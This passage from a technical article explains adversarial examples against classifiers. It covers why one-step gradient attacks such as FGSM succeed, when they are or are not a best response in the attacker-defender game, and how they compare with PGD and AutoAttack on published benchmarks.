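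In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) proved that one gradient step can fool random ReLU networks of any fixed depth, provided the narrowest layer is wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. The perturbation needed is still a fraction of order 1/√n of the input's length, but the constant in front grows exponentially with depth. Some limit on depth is unavoidable because a random ReLU network whose depth grows polynomially with n can compute an almost constant function, which has no nearby sign change to find.

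These results left open whether exponentially wide networks are safer. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, showed that they aren't, and extended the result to a much broader class of activation functions. They did so by showing only that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, which is all that a one-step attack uses. The earlier one-step proofs showed this for every direction around x.

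Image classifiers usually have convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that one gradient step of constant Euclidean length flips the output of a random convolutional network with probability at least 0.95. If most of the input's entries are not close to zero, this step is again of order ‖x‖/√n. The proof assumes a fixed depth, limits on how the layer widths change, and a smooth activation function. The last assumption excludes ReLU, but Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result holds for ReLU too.

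Like FGM, all of these attacks step along the gradient itself rather than its signs. For random networks the difference is probably small. Montanari and Wu show that the gradient of a random two-layer network is close to a vector of independent Gaussian entries. With such a gradient, a sign step changes the network's output, to first order, about 80% as much as a gradient step of the same Euclidean length. A sign step about a quarter longer should therefore have the same effect, although the theorems do not cover sign steps.

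The larger gap is between random and trained networks. Training ties the weights to the data and pushes the scores of training images away from zero, so the cancellation that keeps a random network's output small may not survive. Training can also change the network's curvature. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear.

Daniely and Schacham trained networks of depth 2 to 8 to distinguish even digits from odd ones in MNIST, after scaling every image vector to length 28. For most of 1,000 test images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units of the original. That distance roughly agrees with the scaling for random networks, but the attack took many steps, so the experiment does not test whether one step would be enough.

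Montanari and Wu also mention a theorem that trained two-layer ReLU networks are vulnerable when the number of training examples is at most √n. For MNIST images, √n is 28, but the training set has 60,000 examples.

### Boundaries that tilt towards the data

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that training can leave the decision boundary very close to the images. Real images fill only a thin region of the space of all possible pixel values. The boundary has to separate the classes inside that region, but the training data barely constrain it outside, so it can tilt toward the images.

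Suppose a linear classifier has two inputs, with every positive example at (1, 0) and every negative one at (−1, 0). Weights of (1, 0) label them all correctly, and the attacker needs ε = 1 to reach the boundary. Weights of (1, 10) give these examples the same labels, because their second coordinate is always zero. But the attacker can now move the score by 11ε, so any ε above 1/11, or about 0.09, changes the label.

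Tanay and Griffin measure tilt as the angle between a classifier's weight vector and that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which picks the class whose average is closer to the input. In this example the angle is about 84 degrees. They report that a linear SVM tilts strongly and overfits when training penalizes large weights only lightly. With a heavy penalty, it approaches the nearest-centroid classifier and the adversarial examples become much weaker.

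They also doubt that linear classifiers on MNIST fail in the same way as deep networks on photographs. The perturbation that fools a linear classifier on 3s and 7s is plainly visible and looks like the average 3 minus the average 7, or the reverse, while the one that fooled GoogLeNet looks like fine-grained noise. On this view, FGSM's success against logistic regression does little to explain why invisible changes fool much better classifiers.

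There is less evidence that tilting explains deep networks. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (Kim, Seo and Jeon, 2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt along directions in which the data hardly vary. The loss gradient is generally perpendicular to the boundary, so without the tilt it would point along the region of real images. The paper finds that adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks lie closer to that region. This fits the conjecture but could have other causes.

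*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives dimension a different role from the one it had in 2014. It ties vulnerability to the number of dimensions the data leave unused, since each adds a direction in which an attacker can leave the region of real images. The enlarged MNIST digits suggest that unused dimensions alone don't make a classifier vulnerable, because it doesn't have to put large weights on them.

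Tilting is compatible with a nearly linear network, since the tilted classifier in the example is itself linear. Tanay and Griffin's account competes only with the claim that high dimension makes the score small compared with its slopes.

### Features that predict well and break easily

The large second weight in the example above was useless, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such weights often help in real data. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if its value correlates positively with the label. It is robustly useful if the correlation remains positive after an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

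Suppose the first input now averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the two vary independently within each class. Using the first input alone gives an accuracy of about 84%. The most accurate classifier has weights proportional to (1, 40) and reaches about 98.7%, so training for accuracy alone favours it. With weights (1, 40), a typical positive example, (1, 0.1), has a score of 5, which an attacker can reduce to zero with ε = 5/41, or about 0.12. A classifier that used only the first input would withstand any ε below 1 on this example.

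To find out whether image datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues changed each training image slightly so that an ordinary network gave it some other label t. They then relabelled the image as t, so the new training set looked mislabelled to a person. In one version they chose t at random, and in another they fixed t for each original class. They trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

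| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled, random t | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabelled, fixed t for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. With random labels, a little information about t might leak into robust features, and a follow-up analysis by Gabriel Goh found a small effect like this. Leakage is a less plausible explanation for the result with fixed labels. The visible content of each image is then paired with the wrong label, so a network that relied on it should do worse than guessing on the test set. The 43.7% accuracy must come largely from patterns in the perturbations that also occur in ordinary images.

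In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built training images that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with considerable robustness. Since the training method was standard, near-linear building blocks can't be the only reason networks are vulnerable, and the training data must also matter.

They do not claim to have found the only cause. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit non-robust features and from which a new network learns nothing useful. Their account also cannot explain adversarial examples in random networks. A random network has seen no data, so it has learned no predictive features, yet one gradient step still flips its output.

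The existence of non-robust features also doesn't explain why a single gradient is enough to find them. A fragile feature could depend on the pixels in such a nonlinear way that an attacker would need a long search. Montanari and Wu point out that non-robust features are compatible with approximate linearity. Training can give large weights to fragile features because they predict the label, and if the network is nearly linear within the attacker's budget, the gradient at the original image gives the direction in which to push them.

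## In which game is the perturbation a best response?

If a network is nearly linear within the perturbation budget, one gradient is a good guide to the most damaging change. That change is a best response only relative to a game that specifies who moves first, what each player knows and what the attacker gains.

### The defender commits and the attacker replies

FGSM fits a game in which the defender moves first, choosing the parameters θ and releasing the classifier. The attacker sees θ and then, for every input x with correct label y, picks a perturbation δ(x, y) that changes no coordinate by more than ε. The attacker's payoff is the loss J(θ, x + δ(x, y), y), averaged over the data, and the defender's payoff is the negative of that average. This is a zero-sum leader-follower game.

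The attacker's best response to a fixed θ is to maximise the loss on each input separately. Each input has its own budget, so changing one photograph a lot does not limit what the attacker may do to the next, and the average loss is highest when the loss on each input is highest. FGSM is an attempt at this maximisation.

The defender's problem is harder, because it has to choose θ while anticipating the reply:

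minimise over θ: the average of max J(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The best-response claim concerns only the inner maximum. Pal and Vidal prove, under certain conditions, that FGSM also belongs to an equilibrium, which is a separate claim.

### From spam filters to gradient steps

The idea of computing an attacker's best reply to a known classifier is ten years older than FGSM. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) described spam filtering as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. They concentrated on a "single-shot version" in which each player makes one move. Their filter was naive Bayes, which adds up a contribution from each feature of a message and compares the total with a threshold. Adversary knows the filter completely and can alter only the malicious messages.

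In this game, each change the adversary makes to a spam message has a cost, and getting the message past the filter has a value. The adversary has no fixed budget. Its best strategy is to find the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the message through, and to make them only if their total cost is less than that value.

Suppose a message exceeds the threshold by 3 points, and the spammer can make any of three changes, which lower the score by 2.5, 1.8 and 1.5 points and cost 3, 2 and 2. The lowest-cost way to get the message through is to combine the 1.8-point and 1.5-point changes, at a cost of 4. The spammer makes both changes if delivery is worth 5, but leaves the message alone if it is worth 3. Picking the changes with the most points per unit of cost would select the 1.8-point and 2.5-point changes, at a cost of 5. Choosing the best combination is a version of the knapsack problem,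 which is NP-hard. Dalvi and colleagues solved it approximately by rounding the scores.

A max-norm budget avoids the knapsack problem, because the attacker can choose the change to each coordinate separately. But it is a cruder model of the attacker's situation, in which every change up to ε carries no penalty and every larger change is impossible.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues interpreted adversarial training in several ways, including as an "adversarial game" and as active learning, in which a model selects new points to be labeled.

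Hamm and Mehra (2017) set out the game explicitly in *Machine vs Machine*. The attacker chooses the perturbed data set, within the bounds, that maximises the average loss, and the defender chooses parameters to minimise that maximum. They describe a gradient attack as a "single-step approximation" to the attacker's maximisation and regard FGSM and its multi-step variants as heuristics for it. This description is accurate for a general network, but against some classifiers the single step attains the exact maximum.

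### The proof for two classes and a linear score

Take a classifier with score w · x + b and labels y = +1 or −1. Its margin on an example, m = y(w · x + b), is positive when the classifier predicts the correct label. Suppose the loss is a decreasing function φ(m) of the margin, such as the logistic loss.

A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w · δ). This is linear in δ, so its lowest value over the box is −ε‖w‖₁, by the same coordinate-by-coordinate argument as for the linearised loss. For every allowed perturbation, then:

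y(w · (x + δ) + b) ≥ m − ε‖w‖₁

The perturbation δ = −yε · sign(w) reaches this lower limit. Since a lower margin means a higher loss, it is a best response.

FGSM produces the same perturbation. The gradient of φ(m) with respect to the input is φ′(m) · y · w. Because φ is decreasing, φ′(m) is negative, so the gradient has signs −y · sign(w).

This last step needs φ′(m) to be strictly negative, and some common losses have flat parts. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that −yε · sign(w) is a best response for the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which is zero for any margin above 1. Suppose the margin is 1.2 and ε‖w‖₁ is 2. This perturbation lowers the margin to −0.8 and raises the loss from 0 to 1.8. But the gradient at the original input is zero, so FGSM computed from this loss leaves the input unchanged.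 The logistic loss has no flat part, so FGSM computed from it gives a best response.

In this game, the best response does not depend on x, so every example with the same label gets the same perturbation. The attacker needs to know the signs of the weights, but not their sizes or the constant b. The best response also maximises the number of errors, because the perturbation that lowers the margin most makes the margin negative whenever any allowed perturbation can.

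That last property makes the jump from 1.6% to 99% errors on handwritten 3s and 7s more informative than most attack results. An attack on a deep network gives only a lower limit on the errors an attacker can cause, since a better attack might cause more. Here, no attack within the same max-norm box could have caused more than 99% errors.

The argument extends to other budgets. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) measure perturbations with a weighted Euclidean length, which lets the attacker move further in some directions than in others. They too replace the attacker's maximisation with a fixed deduction from the margin. They assume a decreasing convex loss, but this step only requires the loss to be decreasing. With equal weights in all directions, the deduction is proportional to ε‖w‖₂, which is how far FGM lowers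 the margin.

### The loss after the best response

Since the best response lowers the margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁, the attacker's payoff has a formula. The logistic loss is ζ(−m), where ζ(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ) is the softplus function. After the attack it becomes:

ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w · x + b))

In the earlier three-coordinate example, the weights are (2, −1, 0.5) and ε is 0.2, so ε‖w‖₁ = 0.7. The margin is 0.6, so the formula gives a loss of ζ(0.7 − 0.6) = ζ(0.1) ≈ 0.74, which matches the loss found there by applying FGSM directly.

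The 2014 paper prints a different expression, ζ(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w · x − b)), in which y also multiplies the ε term. The two expressions agree when y = +1, but when y = −1 the printed version has the wrong sign in front of ε‖w‖₁, so the attack appears to help the classifier. For an example with label −1 and score −0.6, the loss before the attack is 0.44. The correct formula raises it to 0.74, while the printed one lowers it to ζ(−1.3) ≈ 0.24. The error probably comes from the paper's statement that the gradient has the signs −sign(w), which is true only for the label +1.

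The defender can put the formula for the attacker's reply into the loss and minimise the result over w and b, without simulating an attacker. This turns the two-player problem into ordinary training.

The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles ℓ1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss to keep the weights small. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the attack's term sits inside ζ, so it adds little to the loss on examples the classifier gets right by a wide margin. With ε‖w‖₁ = 0.7, the attack adds about 0.31 to the loss when the margin is 0.6 and about 0.007 when the margin is 5. Weight decay with coefficient ε would add 0.7 in both cases.

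### Ties between best responses

A zero weight creates ties, just as a zero gradient entry does, and losses with flat parts create many more. Balcan and colleagues show that under the hinge loss, an example far enough from the boundary has zero loss under every allowed perturbation. With ε‖w‖₁ = 0.7 and a margin of 2, the worst perturbation leaves a margin of 1.3 and the loss is still zero, so every allowed perturbation is a best response, including no change. With a margin of 1.2, the worst perturbation leaves a margin of 0.5 and the loss is positive. They state in a lemma that the best response is then unique, which is right if no weight is zero.

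If the attacker's payoff counts only errors, several perturbations usually tie as best responses. Any allowed perturbation that changes the label is a best response, and if none changes it, all allowed perturbations are best responses. Ties make no difference to a defender who has already committed to a classifier, since the attacker's payoff is the same. They can matter if the defender can reply, because a classifier fitted to one of the tied perturbations may do badly against another.

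### A third class can send the attack the wrong way

The proof relies on the attacker having a single score to lower. With several classes, the attacker can raise the loss by raising the score of any wrong class, but a change that raises one score may lower another. Goodfellow and colleagues note that usually no single perturbation aligns with the weights of every class.

A linear classifier with two inputs and three classes is enough to make FGSM fail. The true class always scores 0, and the two rivals score:

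A: −1.5 + x₁ + x₂

B: −1.5 − 1.2x₁ + 0.2x₂

The input is (0, 0) and the budget is ε = 1. The rival scores A and B both start at −1.5, so the classifier is right. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, and here it equals ln(1 + eᴬ + eᴮ).

Both rivals have the same probability at the original input, so they have equal weight in the gradient. Raising x₁ helps A at a rate of 1 and hurts B at a rate of 1.2, so the net effect is slightly negative. Raising x₂ helps both. The gradient is about (−0.031, 0.185), so FGSM plays (−1, +1).

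| Perturbation | Score of A | Score of B | Cross-entropy | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.37 | right |
| (−1, +1), FGSM | −1.5 | −0.1 | 0.76 | right |
| (+1, +1) | 0.5 | −2.5 | 1.00 | wrong |

FGSM moves the input toward rival class B, whose score stays just below that of the true class. Moving toward A instead, with the perturbation (+1, +1), would have changed the label and produced a higher loss. That perturbation is the best response under the cross-entropy payoff. With linear scores, the cross-entropy is convex in the input, so its maximum over the box lies at a corner, and the other two corners give losses of only 0.25 and 0.49.

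Taking more steps from the same starting point does not help here. As x₁ falls, B increases relative to A, so the gradient points even more strongly towards lower x₁, and a multi-step sign attack from (0, 0) also ends at (−1, +1).

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, measured how often this kind of failure occurs in a million random linear classifiers with three classes and a single input. They attacked each classifier with PGD from two random starting points. When some allowed perturbation could cause an error, PGD found one 96.16% of the time. When allowed perturbations could reach only one of the two wrong classes, the rate fell to 92.39%. Allowed perturbations can reach few wrong classes in a good classifier, so an attack that follows the combined loss is more likely to miss the errors that remain possible.

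Their remedy is to attack each rival class separately. A rival's lead is its score minus the true class's score. When the scores are linear, so is the lead, and one sign step maximises it exactly. In the example, A's lead has gradient (1, 1), and the step (+1, +1) succeeds. B's lead has gradient (−1.2, 0.2), and the step (−1, +1) fails, so the attacker keeps the step against A.

With C classes, this takes C − 1 gradients. If the model is linear, it is guaranteed to find an error whenever one exists within the budget. Gowal and colleagues expect the method to do well on deep networks that are close to linear within the budget, but they also construct cases in which ordinary PGD does better.

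### Curvature can make the step backfire

FGSM can fail even on a one-dimensional input if the loss is nonlinear. Suppose that moving the input by δ changes the loss by δ − 3δ². The slope at the original input is 1, so FGSM increases the input by the full budget ε. With ε = 1, the loss changes by 1 − 3 = −2, so the attack reduces the loss it was meant to increase.

The best response is δ = 1/6, where the loss is about 0.083 above its starting value. FGSM cannot find a maximum inside the box like this one because it always uses the full perturbation budget. A linear function has no peaks inside the box, so an attacker who relies on the linear approximation has no reason to stop before the boundary.

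The full step is the best response for budgets ε up to 1/6. Between 1/6 and 1/3 it overshoots the peak but still raises the loss, and beyond 1/3 it lowers the loss. An attacker that knows only the gradient can't tell which of these ranges its budget falls into.

### A bound on the shortfall

How much an attacker can lose by playing FGSM depends on how far the loss departs from a straight line within the budget. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure this by the largest gap between the true loss and its first-order approximation:

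γ = max |L(x + δ) − L(x) − g · δ|, over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here L is the loss as a function of the input and g is its gradient at x. This quantity is the local linearity error. Qin and colleagues use it to bound how much any perturbation can change the loss. It also bounds how far FGSM can fall short of the best response.

Let δ* be a best response and δᶠ the FGSM perturbation. By the definition of γ, the linear approximation is off by at most γ at each of them. FGSM maximises g · δ, so g · δ* ≤ g · δᶠ. Therefore:

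L(x + δ*) ≤ L(x) + g · δ* + γ ≤ L(x) + g · δᶠ + γ ≤ L(x + δᶠ) + 2γ

So FGSM falls short of the best response by at most 2γ, because the approximation can underestimate the loss at the best response by up to γ and overestimate the loss at FGSM's perturbation by up to γ. By the same reasoning, FGSM must raise the loss if its predicted gain, ε‖g‖₁, exceeds γ. In the example with δ − 3δ², the predicted gain is 1 and γ is 3, so this guarantee doesn't apply.

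| Game | γ | Bound, 2γ | Actual shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, linear score (three-coordinate example) | 0.059 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Three classes, linear scores | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Change in loss δ − 3δ², ε = 1 | 3 | 6 | 2.08 |
| Change in loss 0.01δ − δ³, ε = 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.98 |

The last row shows that the bound cannot be improved much in general. The slope at the original input is barely positive, so FGSM increases the input by 1, which lowers the loss by 0.99. Decreasing the input by 1 would have raised the loss by 0.99.

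The first row shows how loose the bound can be. The logistic loss is curved, so γ is positive, but FGSM is still exact. A small γ is enough for FGSM to be close to a best response, but it isn't necessary.

If the loss is convex in the input, as in the top two rows, one γ drops out of the bound and the shortfall is at most γ. This is because a convex function never lies below its linear approximation, so the approximation cannot overestimate the loss FGSM achieves.

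For a deep network, computing γ is a hard maximisation over the box. Qin and colleagues estimate it with 50 gradient steps. This search may miss the largest gap, so twice the estimate indicates the possible shortfall but is not guaranteed to bound it.

### The highest loss is not always an error

The 2γ bound limits the shortfall in loss, but an attacker who wants wrong labels may do badly even when that shortfall is zero. The three-label example at the start showed that a classifier can label an input correctly at a loss of 0.92 and incorrectly at a loss of 0.80.

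Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this mismatch undermines the usual game. They point out that with enough classes, the loss can be arbitrarily high without an error. If a classifier spreads its probability almost evenly over K labels but slightly favours the right one, the loss is close to ln K, which grows without limit as K increases. A classifier that gives the right label a probability of 0.49 and one wrong label 0.51 is wrong with a loss of only 0.71.

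They also construct a linear classifier in which the attacker maximises the loss but does not cause a misclassification. It has three classes with scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁, and the first class is correct. The input is (0, −1), so the scores are 1, 0 and 0. The attacker can move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8.

| Perturbation | Scores after the attack | Cross-entropy | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
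| (0, 0.8) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.97 | right |
| (0.57, 0.57) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | wrong |

Robey and colleagues show that (0, 0.8) gives the highest cross-entropy within the budget. FGM also produces this perturbation, because the two rivals' contributions to the gradient cancel along x₁, leaving it pointing along x₂. One gradient step is therefore a best response when the attacker's payoff is the loss, but it gains nothing when the payoff is an error, even though another perturbation within the budget would cause one.

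This happens because cross-entropy depends on the scores of both rival classes. Moving along x₁ raises one score and lowers the other, so it adds little to the loss. But an attacker who wants an error needs only one rival class to outscore the correct one.

This conflict cannot arise with two classes, because the loss then depends only on the margin. The perturbation with the highest loss therefore causes an error if any allowed perturbation does. This also holds for nonlinear classifiers, though finding that perturbation may be difficult.

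For more than two classes, Robey and colleagues propose that the attacker maximise the largest lead of any rival class's score over the true class's score. This lead is positive exactly when the classifier misclassifies the input, so they prove that, for any classifier, maximising it yields an adversarial example whenever one exists within the budget. However, an attacker facing a deep network has no guarantee of finding the maximum.

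They argue that the defender should keep minimising a loss such as cross-entropy because, suitably scaled, it is an upper bound on the error. Minimising the loss therefore forces the error down, but an attacker who maximises it may not cause any errors. The two players then have different objectives, and the game is no longer zero-sum.

The mismatch seems modest in practice. Robey and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD, with ε = 8/255. Its robust accuracy was 45.91% under a 40-step PGD attack and 43.64% under a ten-step version of their own attack. Part of that gap may come from extra computation, since their attack targets every wrong label separately and so computes more gradients in total. Gowal and colleagues compared the two payoffs within ordinary PGD and found that, for most models, maximising the largest lead worked about as well as maximising cross-entropy.

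## How close does one step come on trained networks?

Nobody can compute the exact best response to a large network, so researchers estimate FGSM's shortfall by running stronger attacks on the same network with the same budget. The difference in accuracy is a lower bound on the shortfall, because the stronger attacks can miss errors too.

### Many small steps instead of one

PGD replaces FGSM's single step with a series of smaller ones. In the version used by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker does the following:

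1. Start from a random point in the box, so that every coordinate is within ε of its original value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every coordinate by α, a step size smaller than ε, in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Clip any coordinate that has left the box or the valid range back to the nearest limit.
5. Return to step 2 until the planned number of steps is complete.

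Kurakin and colleagues had introduced nearly the same attack, the "basic iterative method", a year earlier. It starts from the original image and changes each pixel by one brightness level per step, taking 10 steps when ε is 8 and 20 when ε is 16.

Small steps help because the linear approximation has to hold only over a short distance. Over a tenth of the budget, its error is about a hundredth as large. In the earlier one-dimensional example, a move of δ changed the loss by δ − 3δ², and FGSM with ε = 1 lowered the loss by 2. PGD starting at δ = 0 with α = 0.1 moves to 0.1, where the slope is still positive, and then to 0.2, where the slope is negative, so it turns back. It then alternates between these two points, which raise the loss by 0.07 and 0.08, compared with 0.083 for the best response.

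PGD can still get stuck. In the other one-dimensional example, the loss changed by 0.01δ − δ³, and the best response was δ = −1, with a gain of 0.99. Starting from zero, PGD with α = 0.1 alternates between 0 and 0.1 and gains nothing. If it starts below about −0.06, however, it follows the slope to −1. About 47% of random starting points in the box lie there, so at least one of five random starts reaches −1 about 96% of the time. This is why careful evaluations repeat PGD from several starting points.

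### A stronger attack is still only a bound

Like FGSM, PGD gives only an upper bound on a network's accuracy against a perfect attacker. Carlini and Wagner warn in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that such a bound may be useless if the attack is weak.

To see whether PGD was missing much higher peaks in the loss, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. It found many separate peaks, far apart in the box, but their losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers concede that gradient methods could miss an isolated, much higher peak. Some of the perturbations PGD found had a negative dot product with the gradient at the original image. To first order, these perturbations should have lowered the loss, so FGSM would never choose them.

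PGD can also fail for a numerical reason. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the probability of the correct label approaches 1. If a classifier's score is 1000 for the correct label and 600 and 200 for two wrong ones, a computer rounds the probabilities of the wrong labels to zero, and the gradient becomes exactly zero. The gradient then gives FGSM and PGD no direction for a step. Dividing all the scores by 100 would restore the gradient without changing any predicted label.

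Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack to avoid such failures. It combines four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds:

- The first is a version of PGD that maximises cross-entropy and adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best point found so far.
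- The second uses the same procedure but targets nine wrong labels one at a time. Its loss divides the gap between two scores by another gap between scores, so multiplying every score by 100 has no effect on it.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again for nine wrong labels.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries to the classifier.

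The gradient attacks run for 100 iterations per target, so the two PGD versions alone can compute 1,000 gradients for one image, compared with one for FGSM.

Croce and Hein tested 49 non-random classifiers that earlier papers had presented as robust. AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the original paper's figure for all but one of them, and by more than ten percentage points for 13. One CIFAR-10 classifier kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of PGD but 0.00% under the full set of AutoAttack attacks.

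Unlike most networks, one MNIST classifier tested with AutoAttack came with a proof that no allowed perturbation could reduce its accuracy below 93.32%. AutoAttack reduced it to 93.96%, so a perfect attacker could have fooled the classifier on at most another 0.64% of the images.

### Paired results on ordinary networks

FGSM should match PGD on a linear classifier with two labels, and it does. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained models to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The attacker could change six numerical features, such as age and working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations each. Logistic regression's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two labels, fell from 76.45% to 64.12% under both FGSM and ten-step PGD. Each PGD step was a fifth of ε, so ten steps could cross the whole box and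 reach the best corner from any starting point.

They also tested a small network with one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units. FGSM reduced its balanced accuracy to 62.77% and PGD to 62.75%. With so few units and only six adjustable inputs, the network may be almost linear within the budget. Rivas and Frank caution that agreement between two attacks does not prove either is optimal.

On image networks the two attacks differ more. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports that with ε = 0.1, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, fell from 81.48% to 17.09% under FGSM and to 2.00% under ten-step PGD. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) reports that with ε = 0.18, a classifier of celebrity photographs had an error rate of 76.3% under FGSM and 100% under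 PGD.

For an undefended network, the difference between the two attacks matters little in practice, because a classifier with 17% accuracy under attack is hardly more usable than one with 2%. The difference matters more when a network appears to resist FGSM.

### Paired results on networks trained with PGD

Mądry and colleagues trained networks on PGD examples and then attacked them in several ways. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on the released networks.

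| Attack | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 56.1% | 95.6% |
| PGD, fewer steps | 50.0% (7 steps) | 93.2% (40 steps) |
| PGD, strongest setting | 45.8% (20 steps) | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 starts) |
| AutoAttack | 44.04% | 88.50% |

(Croce and Hein measured slightly different accuracies on unaltered images, 87.14% and 98.53%, so the last row may not match the others exactly.)

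FGSM overestimates the robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network by at least ten points. On MNIST, it produces an error rate of 4.4%, compared with 10.7% for the strongest PGD attack. That gap is smaller in percentage points, but FGSM still misses more than half of the errors. Most of AutoAttack's success on MNIST came from Square Attack, which alone reduced accuracy to 88.56%, while neither of the two PGD versions got below 90.57%.

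FGSM still finds most of the errors on CIFAR-10 after a network has been trained on multi-step attacks. On the celebrity photographs, the gap between FGSM and the iterative attack nearly closed after such training. The network trained on basic iterative examples had an error rate of 24.1% under FGSM and 27.4% under the iterative attack.

### Larger budgets and the overshooting puzzle

Mądry and colleagues found that at small ε the loss is often linear enough for FGSM's examples to be close to PGD's. FGSM should fall further short of PGD as ε grows, and Kurakin and colleagues give a clear example in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They attacked Inception v3, an undefended ImageNet classifier with about 78% accuracy, by pushing each image toward its least likely label.

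| ε, out of 255 | Accuracy after one step | Accuracy after many steps | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.8% | 23.3% | 7.5 |
| 4 | 27.2% | 5.5% | 21.7 |
| 8 | 27.2% | 1.8% | 25.4 |
| 16 | 29.5% | 0.7% | 28.8 |

The multi-step attack does more damage with every increase in ε, but the one-step attack does less damage at 16 than at 8. A best response can't become less harmful as the budget grows, because an attacker with a budget of 16 can make every change available at 8. The one-step attack is therefore not a best response at 16.

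FGSM can fool fewer images at a larger ε because it may overshoot, as it did on the loss δ − 3δ². A short step may land in a region where the classifier is wrong, while a longer one passes through it. Kurakin and colleagues used 50,000 images, so the 2.3-point rise in accuracy from ε = 8 to ε = 16 means the network misclassified at least 1,150 images at ε = 8 that it classified correctly at ε = 16.

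*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) reports the same effect on Inception v3 for ε between 1 and 40. Iterative attacks soon reached a 100% success rate, while FGSM's success rate fell at large ε. The paper attributes this fall to the decision boundary no longer looking linear over such distances.

At very large ε, FGSM becomes damaging again because it destroys the content of the picture. In the other 2016 paper by Kurakin and colleagues, it roughly halved Inception v3's accuracy at the smallest ε they tried, had about the same effect up to ε = 32, and brought accuracy close to zero only at ε = 128, when people couldn't recognise the pictures either.

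An attacker can avoid most of the overshooting with little extra computation. The *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a library of attacks and defences, includes a version of FGSM that tries increasing step lengths until the label changes. All the lengths can share one gradient, so each extra attempt needs only a forward pass. If the attacker stops at the first success, an attack that works within a small budget also works within a larger one, as long as the search includes every length tried for the smaller budget. The search still follows a single straight line, so it misses any perturbation off that line.

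More steps don't guarantee a strong attack either, and the choice of loss can matter more. When Kurakin and colleagues ran the basic iterative method with the true label on the same undefended network, accuracy at ε = 16 was still 25.9%, compared with 0.7% for the multi-step attack aimed at the least likely label.

### How linear is the loss in practice?

FGSM's shortfall in loss is at most 2γ, where γ is the local linearity error. Qin and colleagues measured γ on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 while training networks on PGD examples. It was on the order of 10 with one or two PGD steps in training, and on the order of 0.1 with four or more. The bound is therefore around 20 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Guessing uniformly among ten labels gives a loss of only 2.30, so a bound of 20 is too loose to be useful.

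An attack that falls 0.2 short in loss can still cause far fewer errors if many images end up near the decision boundary. That may explain part of the ten-point gap between FGSM and PGD on the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with seven-step PGD.

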